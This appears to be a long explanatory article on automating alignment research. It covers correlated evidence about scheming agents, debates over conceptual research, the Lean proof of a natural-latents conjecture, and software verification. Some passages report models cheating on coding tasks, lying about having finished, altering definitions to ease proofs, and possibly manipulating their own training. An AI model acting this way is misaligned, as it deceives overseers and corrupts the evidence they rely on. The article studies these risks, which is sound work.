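A smaller example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Five papers each report a test that the new agent passed. Before the tests, its developers thought there was a 50% chance that it was scheming. An agent that isn't scheming always passes. All five tests depend on the same assumption, which has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, a scheming agent passes each test only 25% of the time, independently of the other tests. If it is false, a scheming agent passes them all.

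A scheming agent therefore passes any single test with probability

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

One pass lowers the chance of scheming from 50% to 0.4 / (1 + 0.4), or about 29%. This is the right conclusion to draw from one paper. A developer who treats the five papers as independent would now multiply, get 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, and put the chance of scheming at about 1%. But the probability that a scheming agent passes all five is really

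0.8 × 0.25⁵ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201

so the chance of scheming is 0.201 / 1.201, or about 17%. The developer thinks the risk is one in a hundred when it is one in six.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if treated as independent | Actual chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 17% |

Further tests of the same kind make the developer more confident without making the agent safer. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the case in which assumption A is false, and tests that rely on A cannot reduce that risk. None of the papers contains a mistake. Each could even include a Lean proof of a theorem of the form "if A holds, unsafe behaviour is rare", but all five theorems would be useless if A were false.

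The developer in the example could have found the shared assumption by reading the papers. Other connections between papers are harder to see. The agents that wrote them may share training data and weights, and the human reviewers may share the same biases. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at the same time. Relying on a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the developers have to trust whoever chose them.

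Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to spot in research done by AI agents. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. They can also produce so much work that reviewers rush. The paper cites the developers' own figures from spring 2026 as evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most such errors fairly easily.

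The paper's examples also include compelling but false mathematical proofs, which Lean would reject. This is an advantage of formal proof, but it applies to only one step toward a safety assessment.

### How Irving holds both views

Resolution's launch post cites the paper as a detailed account of how Resolution's plan could go wrong. Resolution intends to study such failures while it tries to make automation work. This is compatible with the paper, which claims that agents must first learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, not that automated alignment research is impossible. The paper also discusses two ways agents could learn to do this.

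Developers could train agents on easier tasks and trust that the skill carries over to harder ones. To know whether it does, they would need a theory that predicts how models generalize. Or they could use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people to supervise AI, for example by splitting a hard judgement into easier parts. Both approaches have open problems, and both are among the research areas of Resolution, the organization Irving founded to work on the problem he had helped to describe.

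One of those open problems is how to oversee a safety assessment, which has to combine probabilities that depend on each other. In debate, by contrast, a claim breaks down into a deductive argument, and a judge can reject the argument after finding one broken step. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing oversight method handles dependent probabilities satisfactorily.

Theory could help here more directly. A theorem can sometimes replace many experiments, and the less evidence an assessment needs, the simpler the connections between the pieces. A theorem's assumptions are also written down, so a reviewer can look for assumptions that several results share.

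Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar method for experimental work, called compactification. An agent condenses a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results, and is scored on how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. That would give part of a fuzzy task a computed score. But if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the condensed version could repeat it and still score well.

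Irving expects fuzzy skills to lag only briefly, partly because he believes companies already train models on other models' judgements of their work. He told 80,000 Hours that this works for somewhat fuzzier tasks but eventually breaks down. He knew of no public chart of progress on tasks without a verifiable reward, and wished there were one. Even if he's right, the paper's argument still applies, because a model can become much better at judging safety evidence without anyone being able to confirm that its judgements are correct.

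### Carlsmith's division

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people evaluate its results. In "number-go-up" research, success means a better score on some measurement, such as how often a model cheats. In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because people have been fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct for a long time, even without a computer. In "conceptual research", people have no experiment or proof to appeal to, so they can only think about the work and argue.

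The categories depend on which tests are available at the time, not on how deep the ideas are. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but its predictions and mathematics could be evaluated, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Debate counted when Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, although researchers can now test it on models.

Formal alignment work is partly conceptual research. A theorem that a prover can check falls outside that category. But Carlsmith observes in a footnote that much of the value of formal work is supposed to come from the formalization itself, and no formal method can confirm that a definition captures the idea behind it. Suppose someone defines an honest AI as one that never asserts a sentence it considers probably false. A prover might show that a system meets this definition, but the proof wouldn't settle whether a system that misleads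 people with carefully chosen true sentences should count as honest. Carlsmith therefore lists attempts to formalize agency or reasoning under logical uncertainty as conceptual research, however much mathematics they contain. Turning a question about alignment into a theorem is conceptual research too.

Carlsmith expects that safe superintelligence will need a lot of conceptual research, and he thinks humans have a poor record of evaluating it. Philosophers and futurists disagree for decades over questions that more argument doesn't settle. He thinks the clearest progress in philosophy has come from proofs, impossibility results and plainly valid arguments, but even then readers have to decide whether to accept the premises.

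He proposes automating the checkable work first, then using that automated research on the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. Before then, large amounts of automated empirical research could show which methods help people judge work they can't evaluate alone. For instance, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether an oversight method helps readers find them. They could also ask a model to forecast events from after its training data ends.

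Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests on completed research projects, so the two sides largely agree on what to do next. They disagree about how much of today's alignment research is already easy to evaluate. Carlsmith treats most experiments on AI models as normal science, which people judge well. Bowkis and colleagues think the hard part is deciding what such an experiment implies about a more powerful system. Carlsmith accepts some of this, since he thinks any safety case is partly conceptual. He notes that this is also true in nuclear energy and aerospace. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because aircraft engineers can learn from a crash and build a better aeroplane.

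### Missing concepts

Some sceptics think the difficulty arises before there is anything to evaluate. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong discussion from July 2026, began with a mathematician whose colleagues were asking what to do now that AI could prove career-defining theorems. One participant remembered that around 2012 to 2014, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization, often described alignment as more of a maths problem than a programming problem. MIRI later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time.

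The writer TsviBT, who had been away from the field for a couple of years, replied that alignment is more a philosophical and conceptual problem than a maths problem. On this view, newcomers can't simply be given a list of the questions that matter. They would have to live with unresolved questions for years and be willing to overhaul their basic ideas, and few people seem inclined to do that. TsviBT's rough guess was that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would still not come close to a solution.

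*A hermeneutic net for agency* (tsvibt, 2023) argues that people can't design an aligned mind while they are confused about minds, and that they don't yet have the concepts to clear up the confusion. The test of a new concept is whether it helps provide ways of thinking adequate to build an AI aligned with what humans want, and no computer can run that test in advance.

Formalizing values too early could do harm. *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025) recommends keeping several provisional concepts of value, because settling on one with fixed boundaries would stop the idea from developing. The essay also proposes that values run "across the grain of the mind". If so, a formal model that stores an agent's values in one variable, as many simple models do, might leave out what makes them hard to understand. A prover using that model would then produce correct theorems about something other than the agent's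 actual values.

Another commenter in the 2026 discussion thought that many problems in agent foundations were either ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician there agreed. The intractable ones often involve proofs about arbitrary programs, which are so complicated and varied that mathematicians can prove little about them in general. Agent foundations has involved such proofs from the beginning, for instance in work on agents that reason about their successors.

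The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem was to find something that behaves like a counterlogical, a claim about what would happen if a mathematical truth were false. For example, an agent that is a fixed program may be certain to choose the left of two boxes, but to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it chose the right box. Given its code, "this program chooses the right box" is false in the same way as "7 + 5 = 13". In ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement of arithmetic, so Lean would accept a proof that the agent wins a prize if 7 + 5 = 13, and also a proof that it wins nothing. Before a prover can help, someone has to decide which properties a sensible answer should have, which the commenter considered a philosophical task. The commenter thought progress was possible, but only if people found formal versions of the problem that were tractable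 and still relevant to AI.

Proponents of theory have several replies. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right definitions may be easy to find, because so few people have looked for them. The study of personas, the human-like characters that models take on, was only one or two years old at the time. He also hopes that useful theories of alignment won't require a full account of how a mind works, just as engineers can describe a steel beam without describing its atoms. *We are confused about agency* similarly argues that people are confused about particular aspects of agency, and that researchers should define these narrowly and work on the ones that matter for safety.

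Definitions get too little attention in mathematics as well as in alignment. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, complains that mathematicians earn their jobs by proving hard theorems and get no credit for definitions, though everyone knows that much of the hard work lies outside proving. This supports Irving's hope that easy gains remain. It also means few mathematicians have built a career on writing definitions, the skill alignment theory needs most.

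Vanessa Kosoy revises definitions when proofs fail, which partly addresses the worry about premature formalization. But failed proofs reveal only some bad definitions, because a definition can support many theorems and still miss the intuitive idea.

Models can now also produce mathematical questions in large numbers. Another participant in the discussion had just released more than 100 pages of open problems across eight research agendas. Claude and GPT generated them while he was writing a survey to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Provers will have plenty to work on, but TsviBT would object that a long list of clear problems could still leave out the ones that matter.

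### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has a different objection, which applies even when researchers solve the problem they set out to solve. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI while such a problem is obviously unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy an AI without solving them.

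If that's right, solving a highly legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment. That leaves less time to work on the illegible problems, so solving the legible one could do more harm than good. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it.

Much of this depends on whether leaders actually wait to deploy. One commenter doubted it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. If leaders deploy regardless, solving a visible problem is useful and doesn't reduce the time available. Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid straightforward improvements because of how others might respond. Dai replied that people who advance AI capabilities could defend their work in the same way.

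Dai also discusses a counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, to learn how to solve a less legible one, such as aligning much stronger models. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another reply was that legibility comes in degrees, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem often makes it clear to everyone else.

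Dai's distinction only partly matches the one between checkable and uncheckable problems. A conjecture in decision theory can be stated precisely in formal terms and still mean nothing to a government minister, so proving it wouldn't hurry anyone into deploying an AI. His worry applies more to a proof that a particular system meets its specification. A company could show the proof to a regulator who understands none of the mathematics, and the regulator might feel reassured about dangers that the specification doesn't cover. But a proof could also make an obscure concern much easier to explain, for example if a prover helped establish that some popular training method must fail under realistic conditions.

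*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists problems that Dai has spent years trying to make clearer. One is that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy if people are to rely on them for safety research. Dai doubts that the relevant people will come to understand every problem on the list, and sees some hope in explaining the problems to future AI advisers instead. But many of them are philosophical, so the advisers would need the philosophical competence that he thinks the field neglects.

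Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* (2026), an interview with Dai, discusses whether the wisdom of AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, maths and science. The LessWrong author hoped for a similar gap, a period in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but not yet competent at planning. If philosophical judgement also lags, theorists in that period would have excellent help with any question they could state, but much less help in judging whether it was the right question.

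## Agent-foundations conjectures and the natural latents theorem

In August 2026 the alignment researcher David Lorell published a Lean proof of a conjecture about natural latents, which are variables that capture what two observations have in common. Lorell and John Wentworth had been trying to prove the conjecture since at least April 2025, and Lorell had spent about a month getting language models to find a proof. This is the fullest known test of machine proof on a conjecture from alignment theory, partly because people had already tried to prove it by hand and recorded how they failed.

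### What two observations share

A latent is a quantity that an observer doesn't see directly but uses to explain what they do see. It mediates between two observables X and Y if they are independent once the latent is known. It is redundant if it can be determined from X alone and also from Y alone. A natural latent has both properties. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of two chunks of gas, far apart in a container at thermal equilibrium. Their shared temperature is a natural latent because an observer can work it out by examining either chunk closely, and once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no further information about the other.

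In a smaller example, A, B and C are three fair coin tosses, X is the pair (A, B) and Y is the pair (A, C). A is a natural latent because it appears in both pairs and is the only thing that connects them. The pair (A, B) also mediates, but it isn't redundant because B can't be determined from Y. A constant is trivially redundant, but it doesn't mediate because it doesn't explain the connection through A.

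Two minds can make exactly the same predictions while using quite different internal concepts. If developers want an AI to protect something that people care about, they would like some assurance that the human concept has a counterpart inside the AI. Plenty of evidence suggests that concepts often match. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have found most of the likely meanings before they hear the word, and neural networks seem to contain representations of many human concepts. But this evidence doesn't guarantee a match, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted conditions under which translation between concepts has to work.

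Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y, and each uses a latent that mediates between X and Y. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from X, as f(X), and also from Y, as g(Y). Given Bob's latent, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are independent too. But f(X) and g(Y) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X itself as his latent, since X trivially mediates between X and Y. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X and, by the same argument, a function of Y, which makes it natural.

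The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the predictions and on how to divide the world into X and Y, which is a strong assumption when one is a person and the other is a superhuman AI. Some pairs of observables also have no natural latent, and the interesting natural latents are usually only approximate.

### Errors in bits

To say how approximate a latent is, Wentworth and Lorell use information theory. The entropy of X measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

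H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 10% of the time has about 0.469 bits. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. I(X;Y|V) is the same quantity for someone who already knows V, so it is zero exactly when V mediates between X and Y.

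The conjecture connects two versions of redundancy. In the stricter version, the latent is a function G of the observables X and Y, called a deterministic natural latent. Its errors are H(G|X) and H(G|Y), the uncertainty about G that remains after seeing one observable. The looser version uses a stochastic natural latent V, which can have some randomness of its own. Its errors are I(V;X|Y) and I(V;Y|X). The first of these is zero if someone who has seen Y would learn nothing more about V from X, even if they are still unsure what V is.

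A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work suggested an example. Depending on the temperature of a bathroom, the mirror may be foggy and a person in it may have goose pimples. The temperature explains why the two are related. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but they still don't know it to the degree. So the temperature is roughly a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. A deterministic one would be something coarser, such as whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. (The example only works if the fog and the goose pimples change at about the same temperature.)

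Deterministic latents have the better theory. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that they are approximately unique, and they translate well. If G is Alice's latent and V is Bob's, a few lines of algebra give

H(G|V) ≤ I(X;Y|V) + H(G|X) + H(G|Y)

so small errors on both sides mean that Bob's latent almost determines Alice's. In a post introducing their paper, also called *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell describe an earlier draft that used stochastic latents as mediocre, with a confusing caveat attached to everything. But stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, and many familiar quantities, like the bathroom's temperature, are of that kind. A researcher who finds one would like to know that a deterministic one exists nearby.

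### The theorem

Lorell's theorem supplies this. There is a number C such that any two observables X and Y with finitely many values have a function G of them for which

I(X;Y|G) + H(G|X) + H(G|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) ]

for every latent V. The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent G, and the bracket is the total error of V. The same C works for all observables, however many values they have. If V is perfect, the bracket is zero and G must be perfect too, which was already known. The difficulty is all in the approximate case.

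Randomness is useful in the following case. Let X be a fair coin and let Y show the same side as X 89% of the time. One possible V is a noisy label. When X and Y agree, V gives their common value with probability 95% and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, V is a coin flip.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, added together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
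| A copy of X | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The noisy label V | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.275 |

No function of X and Y gets below 0.500 here, so C must be at least 0.500 / 0.275, or about 1.82. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that many hours of numerical search found no larger ratio for two-valued observables. For three-valued observables, the ratios they found clustered around 1.79.

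G can't always be a constant or a copy of one observable, though the table might suggest it. Harwood and Gillen tried to build a proof that way, and a commenter showed that it fails in general with an example much like the three coins above. In the three-coin case, a constant has an error of 1 bit and so does a copy of X or Y, but coin A has no error. A proof has to find the equivalent of coin A in every distribution that has one, including those where it is blurred.

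### The proof that failed

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof, then spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. In August they announced a proof with a constant of 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) and closed the bounty. They expected to drop stochastic latents almost entirely and to make the result the basis of nearly all their later work on natural latents.

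The proof first replaced V with a fresh copy, resampled given only one of the observables. This makes one of the redundancy errors exactly zero, and a separate theorem was supposed to guarantee that the other errors grow by only a small factor. An optimization step then led to a latent that behaved like the exact case and could be simplified into a function.

Harwood and Gillen had meant to try for the bounty. When it closed, they decided to work through the proof and improve the constant. After about 20 hours they found that the theorem about resampling was false. Its proof approximated the distance between two probability distributions by the first terms of a series and dropped the third-order term as negligible. This approximation works when the two distributions assign nearly the same probability to each outcome. But the construction in the proof shrank both probabilities together without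 bringing their ratio closer to 1, so the dropped term never became negligible.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests but attributed them to rounding error. The mistake was understandable, since almost all the probability in these examples sits on one outcome, and one later version used probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰. One of the two people who found the flaw was also convinced at first that it was numerical error, and spent a day looking for it in the code. The mathematics software the pair switched to for exact arithmetic had a bug that occasionally lost precision. With Lorell's help, they eventually strengthened the counterexample until the resampled latent's error was unboundedly larger than the theorem allowed.

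This episode is a good argument for formal proof. Two people who knew the subject well had worked on the proof for months, and it was public for about two months before anyone noticed the dropped term, which Lean would have rejected. The translation theorem for Alice and Bob still holds because its proof doesn't use the conjecture, but Wentworth and Lorell had lost their reason for setting stochastic latents aside.

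The conjecture itself was also not refuted, since the counterexamples only ruled out one way of proving it. At the end of October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired the resampling step by measuring errors differently. The version with the original error measure remained open. By January 2026, Harwood and Gillen almost had a proof for the special case where X and Y are both fair coins, but they had no good leads on the rest. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the conjecture in a year or two, and that it would make a good test case.

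### From 1771 to below 7

Finding a proof took seven months. Lorell tried various ways of having frontier models translate the problem into Lean and search for proofs, an approach he compared to Resolution's. The first proof established the theorem with C = 1771, and Lorell didn't try to explain where that number comes from.

Other people had tried models on the same problem with less success. One spent around two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background. The model claimed a similar result with a large constant, but the user didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version. A week later, after finding and fixing flaws dozens of times, the model still estimated that it would finish in a couple more sessions, and the user gave up. Another person had been using leftover tokens on the problem before each weekly reset. So in the summer of 2026 a capable model and a precise statement weren't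 enough by themselves, and the outcome seems to have depended a good deal on how the work was organized.

Once a proof existed, the constant C fell quickly. Claude Fable lowered it to 698, and further versions of the proof brought it to 517, then 96, then below 7. For the lower bound, Lorell's numerical tests repeatedly gave a ratio of about 1.838. A participant then proved that C must be at least 1.948, and the lower bound has since passed 2. The best possible constant is therefore between 2 and 7, which means the failed human proof reached a true claim, that C can be 9, by a wrong argument.

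The size of C matters in practice. For two one-bit observables, either a constant or a copy of X always has a total error of at most 0.5 bits, because I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) add up to H(X), which is at most 1. With C = 1771, the theorem improves on this trivial bound only if V has a total error below about 0.0003 bits. With C = 7, the threshold rises to about 0.07 bits, which is much more realistic. Large constants matter less for large observables. If X and Y have a thousand bits each, the trivial bound is 500 bits, and the theorem improves on it even with C = 1771 once V's error is below about 0.28 bits.

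Another participant, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that grows with that number. With more than two observables, a latent can be strongly redundant, meaning that each observable alone determines it, or weakly redundant, meaning that it can still be worked out if any one observable is missing. The participant wanted a bound for strongly redundant latents and had read and approved the formal definitions, but later noticed that the first proof gave a bound for weakly redundant ones. An updated version covers both kinds and the cases in between.

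### A stronger version that is false

One participant disliked that the theorem adds the errors together, because G could in principle mediate much worse than V and make up for it with low redundancy errors, or the reverse. A stronger theorem would require G to mediate at least as well as V, and would then bound G's redundancy errors by a multiple of V's. Another reader passed on a counterexample to this stronger version, which Claude Opus 5 found and which can be checked by hand.

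Let X be a fair coin, and let Y differ from it with probability q = 0.1. Then H(X|Y) is 0.469 bits and I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. Let V reveal X with probability 0.1, decided by a separate random draw, and otherwise be blank. When V reveals X, there is nothing left to explain, and when it is blank, the whole connection between X and Y remains. So

- I(X;Y|V) = 0.9 × 0.531 ≈ 0.478
- I(V;X|Y) = 0.1 × 0.469 ≈ 0.047
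- I(V;Y|X) = 0

The stronger theorem would need a function G with I(X;Y|G) of at most 0.478 bits. A constant G fails because it leaves all 0.531 bits unexplained. The four possible pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0), taken in that order, form a loop in which neighbours share either their X or their Y. A non-constant G must change value at least twice around this loop, because it has to return to its starting value. Each change leaves G uncertain given only the shared coordinate, which adds 0.469 / 2 bits to the sum of the redundancy errors. That sum is therefore at least 0.469 bits, and a copy of X achieves exactly that.

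The deterministic error is 0.469 bits, 10 times V's 0.047. If V instead reveals X with probability 0.01, the ratio is 100, so no fixed constant can bound it.

This does not contradict Lorell's theorem, because V's total error is 0.478 + 0.047 = 0.525 bits, which is worse than the copy's 0.469. The stronger version fails because V can copy X one tenth of the time and carry no information the rest of the time, while a function has to do one or the other. It also fails only narrowly. If G is allowed to be 0.054 bits worse than V at mediation, the constant qualifies in the first example and has no redundancy error. The participant who had proposed the stronger version accepted that it was false and began working on a weaker one.

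This was arguably a more instructive use of a model than proving the main theorem. It took a few lines, anyone can check it with a calculator, and it explains why adding the errors is right.

### Who checked the statement

When Lorell announced the proof, one reader objected that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell meant. The kernel can't rule this out, and models sometimes add assumptions or change definitions to make a proof easier.

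Another person had already formalized the same conjecture without AI, before Lorell's post appeared. They used Lorell's files, with a small amount of code to bridge the differences, to prove their own version of the statement. They also ran the result through Comparator, which checks whether a solution proves the statement in a separate target file and is harder to trick than Lean's ordinary check. They concluded that they no longer needed to trust any AI output. Two people who formalize a conjecture separately could still misunderstand it in the same way, but they are unlikely to make the same accidental coding error.

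Models also reviewed the proof. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the version with C = 698 from scratch and confirmed that it contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that the main theorems other people would import still stated 1771 instead of the advertised 698. These reviews are useful but weaker evidence than the independent formalization because, as one reader pointed out, a model that reads another model's work may pick up the same tendencies, including a tendency to cheat.

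### What the proof was worth

Lorell has a proven answer to a question that had blocked the research for over a year, but no readable argument for it. He chose not to write out the first proof in prose because he thought it unfit to show people. When a reader asked why the problem had been so hard, and whether some missing theory would make the proof short, Lorell didn't know and hadn't studied the proof's details carefully. He saw not having to study them as both a drawback and an advantage of working in Lean.

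Wentworth and Lorell had reported that the failed 2025 proof gave them new insight into natural latents, including a surprise about how optimal latents behave. They seemed to learn more from it than from the first correct proof, though improved versions of the correct proof may still bring insight. Lorell expected a nearly optimal constant to reveal far more about the structure of the problem, because crude methods can be enough to prove a constant of 500 when the true one is about 2. His next priorities were a smaller constant, a simpler proof, and ideally a constructive one that shows how to build G.

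The last of these matters for practical use, since the theorem establishes only that a suitable G exists. A researcher could find it by trying every way of grouping the possible pairs of values, but even two observables with four values each have 16 pairs, which can be grouped in more than 10 billion ways.

It is less clear how much the theorem advances alignment. In 2025 its authors expected a great deal to depend on it. One person who worked on the later improvements enjoyed the challenge but didn't think the problem was particularly important to the wider research programme on natural abstractions, compared with lots of other work. Both views can be reasonable. The theorem lets theorists use the convenient definition without losing much generality. But it doesn't establish whether honesty or human wellbeing is a natural latent of anything, or whether a particular neural network has learned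 it, and the alignment case for the research depends on questions like those.

### Which other questions are ready for a prover

The natural latents conjecture was well suited to Lean because it involves two variables with finitely many values and a few standard quantities. A mathematician from outside the field could state it in an afternoon. Other parts of agent foundations are harder to state, though several have precise theorems.

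Open-source game theory is probably the furthest along. It studies programs that can read each other's source code before choosing what to do, often in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A very cautious program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. A more flexible one searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs can cooperate even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says roughly that if a system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", then it can prove P. Here P is "both programs cooperate". A proof of P would lead both programs to cooperate, which would make P true, so P is provable, and with enough time both programs find the proof.

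*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* presents the first Lean 4 formalization of this proof-based branch. It covers nine programs, or 45 pairings if each program also plays against itself. People wrote and checked a theorem about the outcome of each pairing, and an AI pipeline then re-proved 40 of the theorems on its own. The pipeline can also start from a plain-language description of a strategy. The paper uses the verified outcomes to work out the Nash equilibria of a game in which players choose which program to submit, and finds a broad range of cooperative equilibria. Proving known results is a less demanding test than proving an open conjecture, but the work shows that the definitions can be written in Lean, which is often the obstacle.

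*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* provides similar groundwork for alignment theory outside agent foundations. It is a Lean library that defines a version of debate between two models, proves that the protocol gives correct results with honest players, and bounds how many queries each participant needs.

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. This criterion is fully precise, but some results about it have never been published. For example, Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on a proof that a certain relaxed version of the criterion admits almost nothing that the original excludes, and a collaborator has described the proof only informally and from memory. A result like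 that would be a natural candidate for a Lean proof.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, is about agents whose hypotheses can't include the true state of the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible environments and gradually learns which one it is in, but the real world is too complicated to be on any such list, partly because it contains the agent. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, this limitation matters for agents that are part of their environment, modify themselves or interact with other agents. Infra-Bayesianism uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. Its proofs rely on a fair amount of standard analysis, which someone would have to connect to the new definitions in Lean.

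There is no widely known machine proof of a new result in either theory, though an unpublished one could easily exist. In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, a mathematician proposes to do some of the groundwork, covering logical induction and work by Wentworth and Kosoy. A person would write every definition and statement, along with small lemmas to test that the definitions behave properly, and AI systems would supply most of the proofs. The mathematician is seeking $7,000 to $30,000 and had no bids. The mathematician concedes that theoretical AI safety is currently held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system.

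Resolution's current work fits that description. Its new agent foundations team consists of Gillen, who helped find the flaw in the 2025 proof, together with Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen lists three current projects: one on understanding concepts, which builds on a theory called condensation, one on trust and legitimacy, and one on finding better foundations for game theory. None of these is yet a list of conjectures for a prover. The team wants new theory that would let people ask more precise questions about how a superintelligent system will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents.

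Resolution hopes its research areas will be sources of problems for one another, and that some deep ideas from agent foundations can be applied to language models sooner than their inventors planned. Gillen, however, thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to efforts to delay or stop its development.

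## Verification conditions for software, neural networks and AI acting in the world

Theorems about natural latents concern idealized variables, but developers also want proofs about the systems they run, which means proving verification conditions. Machines have become good at proving these conditions, so the benefit of verification depends mostly on what people can state formally. A program is already written in a formal language, and its users can often say what it should do. A neural network is defined just as exactly, but it is much harder to state its intended behavior mathematically. If an AI acts in the world, people also have to describe that world formally.

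### Software

Suppose an AI agent orders office supplies, and its developers want to keep it within a budget B. They route its purchases through a short program:

```
spent := 0
for each price p on the list:
    if spent + p ≤ B:
        buy the item
        spent := spent + p
```

The specification is that if B is at least 0, then "spent" is at most B when the program ends. The list can have any length, so a verifier relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. Here "spent ≤ B" will do. From the code, the specification and the invariant, the verifier works out four verification conditions:

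- Before the loop: if B ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ B.
- A round with a purchase: if spent ≤ B and spent + p ≤ B, then spent + p ≤ B.
- A round without one: if spent ≤ B and spent + p > B, then spent ≤ B.
- After the loop: if spent ≤ B, then spent ≤ B.

All four are obviously true, so the program meets its specification for every possible list. In bigger programs the invariant is usually more complicated than the specification, and finding it is much of the work. Search is well suited to finding invariants because a wrong guess is harmless, since it leads to a condition that nobody can prove and the search tries another.

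The developers still have to choose the specification, and this one has two weaknesses. A program that never buys anything satisfies it. Also, on a computer with 64-bit whole numbers, a very large price can make spent + p wrap around to a negative number. The program would then buy the item and exceed the budget the developers meant to enforce, while the variable "spent" stayed below B.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could write code together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. One task is to add two binary numbers. The specification requires that if both inputs consist only of 0s and 1s, so does the output, and that the output's value is the sum of the inputs' values. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass verification conditions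 to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write the proofs itself, which probably explains much of the gap. Most tasks asked for a single function.

A year later, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent wrote code and proofs that met every specification in 27 of the repositories, and no agent succeeded on ten others. Writing their own code helped agents when they could replace an awkward algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. On harder repositories, agents often broke proofs in one file by changing code in another. They also tended to prove each specification separately, without building the library of lemmas that a large proof needs.

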